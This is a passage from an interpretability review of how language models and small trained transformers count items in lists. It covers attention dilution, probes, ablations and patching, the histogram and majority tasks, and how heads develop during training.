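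Ait Hou and colleagues tried a much smaller change, putting 40 copies of a neutral sentence before the list, which lengthened the prompt from about 55 to 815 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 100% to 90% on lists of five and from 5% to 0% on lists of thirteen. The second drop isn't very informative, because accuracy was already so low. They don't count the test as evidence against the idea that attention becomes diluted on long lists, because that idea concerns competition among the counted items, and the padding adds no items to count.

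All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item at the longest length. This contradicts the view that splitting items into more tokens makes counting harder, but the strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to tell apart. One of Dai and Fan's models counted up to 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. A fixed depth limit doesn't predict such differences, but late components that respond to particular formats could produce them.

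The answer format matters less than the misaligned-rows explanation suggests. Dai and Fan repeated their test with the answer in English words, which use different rows of the output matrix. Across seven configurations, the longest list the models could count was 0.80 to 1.28 times as long as with digits, with a median ratio of 1.00. The rows for number words could be equally misaligned, but it would be a strange coincidence if they led to the same limit. At least one of these models reasons before answering, so its limit may arise in the written reasoning.

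A larger change, asking the models to list the items before giving the number, nearly eliminated the errors. Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B reached at least 97% accuracy on both even and odd lengths from 10 to 15. This result is consistent with every explanation, because writing the items down changes both the information available to the model when it answers and the model's state at that point.

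### From short lists to long passages

No study has varied all four features in the same model. Of these researchers, only Shan and colleagues examined internal states on passages of about 10,000 tokens, where they confirmed the growing overlap. The other explanations remain untested at that length.

Their patching experiments can't fill this gap, because they exchanged answer states only between passages that the model had counted correctly. The best sign of a late loss in long passages is that, in Gemma-4-E4B's bullet lists, a probe recovered the true total more often than the model wrote it. There is no comparable evidence for immediate answers.

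The closest comparison between short and long texts comes from experiments on Qwen3-8B. A probe recovers the count in 98.7% of Garcia's paragraphs but in only 67% of the 10,000-token passages, which suggests that the count becomes less precise in long texts. However, Garcia's probe could use all 4,096 coordinates of the state, while Shan and colleagues first reduced the state to 16 coordinates and may have discarded part of the count. Applying Garcia's probe to long passages that the model miscounts would help decide between the explanations. If the probe recovered the correct count of ten where the model wrote eight, the error would have arisen after the count had formed.

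Both kinds of failure may occur together. In the six open models Dai and Fan studied, the count readable from early layers keeps rising beyond the length at which the model loses count, but it rises at only 0.3 to 0.5 of its earlier rate in five models and almost stops in the sixth. In the last layer, the reading falls as the true count rises. The early signal therefore weakens before the late layers distort it further. The models were counting identical letters in unbroken sequences, so the result may not apply to records separated by pages of other text.

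## Small transformers trained to count

A pretrained model has already learned its way of counting when researchers examine it, and they know little about the text it learned from. When researchers train a small transformer from scratch, they choose every example, can measure every head, and can save the network at intervals to see which parts develop first. They can also train two networks that differ in a single respect. Comparing Qwen3-8B's two modes can't show what learning from written lists contributed, because the same weights give immediate answers and write reasoning traces.

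Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count characters. Each input is a query naming three target characters, followed by 256 shuffled characters from a passage of Shakespeare. The network must output the total number of times the three occur, which ranges from one to ten. One network learns to give the total immediately, while the other first lists the matches in order, without numbering them. For a text with one b, four w's and two k's, it might write "w w k k w w b" and then seven. Both networks have four layers with eight attention heads each, about 12.7 million parameters, and a budget of 10,000 training steps.

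On 100 new inputs, the list network gets 95% of totals right and the immediate network gets 21%. Always giving the same number would score 10%. The lists make a large difference under otherwise equal conditions, but they provide two things at once, room to work step by step and feedback on every match during training. After the first 1,500 training steps, the immediate network learns only from the total and the fixed markers around it.

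### Broad heads in the first layer

Shan and colleagues scored all 32 heads in each network with the measures they had used on pretrained models. Heads that spread their attention over many matches appeared in the first layer of the immediate network. Heads that attended only to the next match appeared in the last layer of the list network.

The first-layer heads can't be selecting characters according to the question, even though their scores suggest they are. At the answer position, a first-layer head computes its query from the embedding of the answer marker, which is the same in every input, so it favours the same characters whichever three the question names. Such a head can still get a high broad retrieval score by favouring rare characters in general, because the three targets are rare, together making up at most 10 in 256 characters. Later layers would then have to pick out the targets.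 Qwen's broad heads lie in layers 22 to 29, where the state at the answer query can already reflect the question, so heads with the same score may be doing different things in the two models.

*Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024), by Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, describes two counting strategies that networks develop, depending on their architecture. The networks solve the histogram task, in which they replace each token in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so "a b a" becomes "2 1 2". In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with the others and collects the matches, and a small feed-forward block is enough to turn the result into a number. In inventory-based counting, the network counts every token in the alphabet and then extracts the count for the token at the current position.

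Attention only averages, so relation-based counting can lose the number of matches. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) illustrates this with a head that attends only to grid cells of one colour and outputs 1 however many there are. One remedy is a marker at the start of the sequence that takes some of the attention from the matches. If the marker and each of $n$ matches get equal weight, the marker's share is $1/(n+1)$, which a feed-forward block can convert into a count.

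The first-layer heads of the immediate network fit the inventory strategy better, since they can't compare the text with the question. This is an inference from the architecture, and disabling the later feed-forward blocks would be one way to test it. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) object that Behrens and colleagues show how networks could implement the two strategies without proving that trained networks do. The networks in the histogram study also let every token attend to later ones, unlike a language model.

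### Counting and formatting

Removing the top four broad heads lowers the immediate network's accuracy from 21% to 7%, which is no better than guessing. But removing control heads from the same layers also lowers it, to 15% on average, which eliminates more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. The controls are also imperfect because each layer has only eight heads, and each control set for the top four includes one of the selected heads.

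The controls always leave head 3 in layer 1 (L1H3) in place, because when Shan and colleagues removed it, on all 100 inputs the network repeated its answer marker instead of giving a number. They then kept the head but replaced the value vector at every position with the one for the letter "o", which was not a target. Since attention weights add up to one, this made the head's output the same for every text, and the network made its original prediction on every input. These predictions therefore didn't require L1H3's output to vary with the text, even though the head would rank as the most important for counting if judged only by the accuracy lost when it was removed.

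L1H3's output can be replaced with a constant without any loss, so the head isn't carrying the count. It seems to supply a fixed signal that the network needs to write a number at all, and setting its output to zero removed that signal. Shan and colleagues also used zero ablation on the pretrained models. Replacing the outputs of Qwen's 32 broad heads with constants would show how much of the damage from ablating them came from losing a fixed signal.

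Zsámboki and colleagues found the reverse, where heads carry the answer but seem useless when tested alone. Their network has one attention layer with 16 heads and no feed-forward block. It reads a string of 0s, 1s and irrelevant 2s, writes one symbol if there are more 1s than 0s and another if not, and then ends the sequence. They tested each head both by fitting a new linear classifier to its output and by passing its output through the network's own output layer with all other heads set to zero.

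With a new classifier, about half of the heads separate the two cases with over 98% accuracy. With the network's own output layer, all but one of the heads score 50%, which is chance. Most heads push strongly towards one of the two symbols regardless of the string, so on their own they always give the same answer. In the full network, these biases balance out and help the network end the sequence at the right moment.

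The successful heads attend about equally to 0s and 1s and hardly at all to 2s. If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the value vectors for the two digits, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ their numbers, such a head outputs approximately

$$\frac{n_0v_0+n_1v_1}{n_0+n_1}=v_0+\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}(v_1-v_0).$$

This average depends only on the proportion of 1s, so three out of five and 60 out of 100 give the same output. It is therefore well suited to deciding which digit is more common, though not to counting. Averaging would also explain why the network succeeds on test strings with 151 to 200 of each digit after training on at most 100. Performance depends almost entirely on the attention pattern. When Zsámboki and colleagues edited the weights so that heads ignored the 2s and divided their attention fairly evenly between 0s and 1s, even the unsuccessful heads became almost perfect.

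### Keeping the place in a list

Shan and colleagues also repeated their main tests of written reasoning on the list network. The table gives each result with its most useful comparison.

| Change to the list network | Outcome | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top 4 targeted heads | Correct next letter | 85.2% | 93.2% without 4 other heads |
| Remove top 8 targeted heads | Correct next letter | 68.2% | 77.3% without 8 other heads |
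| Blank the matches in the text | Correct next letter | 21% | 96% unmodified |
| Blank the latest list item, or the whole list so far | Correct next letter | 79% | 96% unmodified |
| Transplant a list item from another point | Next letter follows the transplant | 45.0% | 29.0% after a random change of equal size |
| Blank the matches in the text | Correct total | 95% | 95% unmodified |
| Blank the finished list | Correct total | 59% | 95% unmodified |
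| Remove head 4 in layer 2 at list letters | Correct total | 45% | 79% to 94% without another head in that layer |

Removing the targeted heads lowers accuracy by only 8 or 9 points more than removing other heads, a much smaller gap than in the pretrained models. On 88 inputs, that gap is about seven or eight correct letters.

The transplant result is also much weaker than its counterpart in Qwen, where the output followed the transplant in 24 of 30 trials. The list network writes the predicted letter in 45.0% of cases after a transplant, compared with 29.0% after a random change and 6.7% without any transplant. The random change is the better baseline because there are only three target letters. A network that had lost its place and wrote one of them at random would match a third of the time, close to the 29.0%. The 16-point margin over that control has a 95% interval of 4.2 to 29.0 and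 rests on 26 pairs from eight inputs. For the next four letters together, the network follows the transplant in 16.7% of cases.

It is unclear how the network keeps track of its place. After training, a nearest-centroid probe correctly identifies the running index in only 15% to 34% of list-item states, depending on the layer, yet the network usually writes the correct next letter. It may therefore track something such as the position of its last match instead of a count. Blanking the latest item does as much harm as blanking the whole list so far, which fits this explanation well.

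Head 4 in layer 2 attends from each listed letter to the separator just before it. The network looks up the letter at that separator, and Shan and colleagues suggest that the head may carry information about the lookup into the finished item. Removing the head at the listed letters lowers the share of fully correct lists from 87% to 39%. This is stronger evidence than the removal of the targeted heads, because every output still has a valid format and removing other heads in the layer does much less damage.

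The list network may get the total from the length of its list. Each item adds two tokens, and blanking the list leaves all positions unchanged, so the distance from the text to the answer still indicates the number of items. That could be why the network gets 59% of totals right with the list blanked, compared with 1% for Qwen. It could also have counted the matches in the text, which was not blanked, but the network trained to count them directly got only 21% right. Relying on length would also explain why the list network gets 95% of totals right when only 87% of its lists are fully correct, since a wrong letter doesn't change the length.

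### A readable count at step 400

When Shan and colleagues give the list network a correct list at step 400 of training, a probe on its answer state recovers the correct total every time. When the network writes its own list, only 2% of its lists and 12% of its totals are correct. The highest targeted retrieval score is 0.006, so no head attends to the next match yet.

The probe result is real but is weak evidence of the ability to count. The supplied lists already identify the matches, so the length of each list gives the total. The network still can't search for the matches itself, and a test with supplied lists doesn't measure that. The running index is an even more misleading sign of progress. The probe finds it in 73.7% of list-item states at step 200 and only 31.4% at the end of training, while the network's success rate rises from near zero to 95%. Shan and colleagues suggest that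 the early figure may reflect the regular structure of the lists.

Zsámboki and colleagues similarly found that some heads separate the two cases extremely well at the start of training, before the network has learned the task. Many heads then switch between separating them very well and very badly, and settle only after about 50 passes through the data. A randomly initialised head can evidently preserve the proportion of 1s by averaging over the string, so a successful classifier doesn't show that training produced the feature it uses.

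The checkpoints also show the order in which heads develop. By step 400, one head's attention from a listed letter to the preceding separator had reached 0.267, long before any head could find the next match among 256 characters. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a different order, in which all heads first concentrate on the statistically most important positions and only later specialise. This order held across changes in initialisation scale, optimiser and dataset size. The order in Shan and colleagues' networks comes from one run per output format.

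### One run and 256 characters

Relying on a single training run is a limitation because networks with the same design can learn different solutions. *Contextual Counting* (2024) trained three copies of each of its small transformers to count the ones in several regions of a sequence. In one example, the trained network counted correctly in some regions and failed in another. Zsámboki and colleagues worked out by hand that a single head of dimension one can solve their task. However, training rarely produced that solution, and networks with more heads learned more reliably across ten runs. Shan and colleagues' 21% may therefore reflect difficulties in training as much as a limit on immediate counting. Their confidence intervals cover variation between inputs, not between trained networks.

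Retrieval is also far easier in a short text. For ten matches to receive half of a head's attention, each needs about 25 times the weight of an ordinary character when there are 246 other characters, compared with about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token in a passage of 10,000 tokens. The small networks also only have to find a single character named in the question, while a model counting city records has to recognise sentences by their meaning.

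Pretrained models could therefore develop similar attention patterns for different reasons and combine them with other states. One sign of such a difference is that the same kind of probe recovers the running index from 70% of Qwen's list items without visible numbers, about twice the best figure for the small network.
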